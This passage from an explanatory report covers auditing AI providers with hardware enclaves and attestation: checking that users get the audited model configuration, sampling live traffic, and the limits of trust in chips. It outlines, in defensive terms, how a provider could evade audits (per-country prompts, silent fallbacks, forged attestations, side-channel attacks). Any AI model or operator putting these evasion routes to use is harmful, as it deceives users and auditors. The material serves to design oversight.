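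Enclave audits of frontier models look feasible, but the published measurements so far come from smaller models. The eight GPUs in that machine had about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fit, but a much larger one would have to run on several machines, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines. NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin system, but the challenges it listed in a CC Summit (2026) talk include attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system.

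### Whether users get the audited configuration

If the test in the enclave finds no drop on either topic, the auditor can conclude only that the files with those hashes performed well on her tasks. The programmer may still be getting different files, because the provider's ordinary servers could load another system prompt or a lower filter threshold an hour later without changing the signed statement.

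An honest provider can have the same gap. Schnabl and colleagues audited a compressed Llama model, which scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge. The uncompressed version scored 58.9 percent, though it was run with a different context size. Their method includes a signed record that the small model was made from the large one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike.

One solution is to run the public service in enclaves too. In the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave loads a model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The programmer's software could automatically warn her if the attestation was missing or was for another model, so she would notice a silent fallback. If she complained later, she could give the auditor the bad answer and proof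 of which model and prompt had produced it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, already works on a similar principle. Willison (2024) quotes the company's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple enters each release in a public log designed so that nobody can delete or alter old entries. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can check the log for consistency, download the software and run it on a Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access that would let Apple staff bypass the protections, even during an outage.

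In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the service's extension to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a similar log of all the Google hardware used for the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

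Apple designed this system to protect privacy, and it decides which software its devices will accept. If it released software that gave vague answers on some subject, phones would accept it like any other release. But the rule for giving those answers would be in files that outsiders could examine, so it would be much harder to keep secret.

The scheme also works because the phone makes the check before it sends anything. A chatbot in a web browser is harder to protect, since the provider supplies the web page and could leave out the check. The programmer would need software from someone other than the provider to make the check.

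For hidden degradation, the attestation also has to cover every part that can change an answer. If it covered only the program that loads the system prompt, the provider could load a different prompt for each country without changing the measurement. The same applies to filters, routing rules, adapters, steering vectors and effort settings. Such coverage is at least partly achievable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) notes that Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. However, every edit produces a new measurement, so a provider that changes its prompt weekly would have to publish a new hash each week, and the auditor would have to rerun at least some of her tests.

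### Checking live traffic instead

A provider that doesn't want to run its whole service in enclaves can let an auditor check a random sample of real requests. For each request, the provider stores the text, the random seed and a hash of the configuration, and regularly publishes a commitment to these records so that it can't alter them later. The auditor picks 300 past requests. An enclave reruns them with the declared configuration and reports how many answers match the originals, so the auditor doesn't have to read anyone's conversation.

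The matches won't be perfect even if the provider is honest, because GPU calculations can vary slightly. Suppose a rerun reproduces 90 percent of an honest provider's answers word for word, and 10 percent of answers from some other configuration.

| Share of requests given another configuration | Expected matches out of 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 270 |
| 1% | 268 |
| 5% | 258 |
| 20% | 222 |

The auditor would easily detect the other configuration if it handled 20 percent of requests, and 5 percent would look suspicious. At 1 percent, she would expect about 32 mismatches, only about three of them from that configuration, so she should sample requests on the suspect topic instead.

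The stored records could be false from the start, so an auditor should also send some questions from ordinary accounts and keep the answers. She can then check for discrepancies between the provider's records of those requests and her own copies.

### What can still go wrong

Researchers keep finding ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite 2021 work on side channels, which are physical or timing clues to what a chip is doing, 2024 work on attacks that interrupt the processor, and a 2025 attack that makes different memory addresses refer to the same place. Apple stated in its 2026 design that it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop such attacks. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and an auditor should reject any attestation from firmware older than the fix.

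Auditing for deliberate concealment is harder than the usual case, where a customer worries about a cloud company, because a provider that owns the building has unlimited, unsupervised access to the machine. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran. Hosting the audit elsewhere reduces this risk for a single test but is less practical for a provider's entire public service.

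Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, because its lowest layers of code are secret and nobody outside can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that this code is the same for every customer, so the operator of a machine can't change it to target one victim. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so people can choose which attestation to believe. But this would put the files in more places, and one broken enclave could leak them.

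The test program is another weak point. If it mistakenly marked all short answers as wrong, the enclave would sign the result like any other. The provider and the auditor may also each want to hide parts of their own code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages while software checks that the hidden passages call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. This protects the secrets but doesn't ensure that a hidden scoring rule is sensible.

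Most importantly, a hash identifies which file ran, but not what the file does. If the provider loads a system prompt that tells the model to be vague about network code, the chip will correctly attest to that prompt, so the auditor still has to read it or run the ablation test. Bicakci similarly points out that when models help assess grant applications, attestation can show that the right model read the right application under the right rules, but not that the decision was good.

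### Working at the provider's office

For many audits, it would be simpler for the auditor to work at the provider's office. She could read the system prompts and filter definitions, ask an engineer why a threshold changed, and run an ablation test the same day on the company's machines, without special hardware or rewritten code. Working on site also suits an investigation better, because one answer often changes the next question, and an enclave runs only the program both sides approved in advance. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, the main bottleneck in enclave testing.

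| | At the provider's office | In an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Confidentiality terms and a security check | The same terms, plus agreed code and software that can run in an enclave |
| What the auditor can examine | Documents, logs, settings and staff | Whatever the agreed program measures |
| Secrecy of her test tasks | Depends on the provider's promises | Protected by the hardware |
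| Evidence that the stated files ran | The provider's word and her own checks | A signed attestation |
| Who else can check the result | Mostly people who trust the auditor | Anyone who trusts the chip maker and has reviewed the software |

An auditor who suspects a single filter and has a cooperative provider should probably inspect it at the provider's office. An enclave is worth the extra work if she wants to keep her test tasks secret and reuse them for years, or if the provider's rivals or another government have to believe the result.

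An auditor can also combine on-site inspection with attestation. During the inspection, she reads and tests the system prompt, filter settings and routing rules, and takes away only their hashes. If the provider's public service runs in enclaves that attest to its whole configuration, she can later compare her hashes with those in the attestations to check whether users are still getting what she examined.
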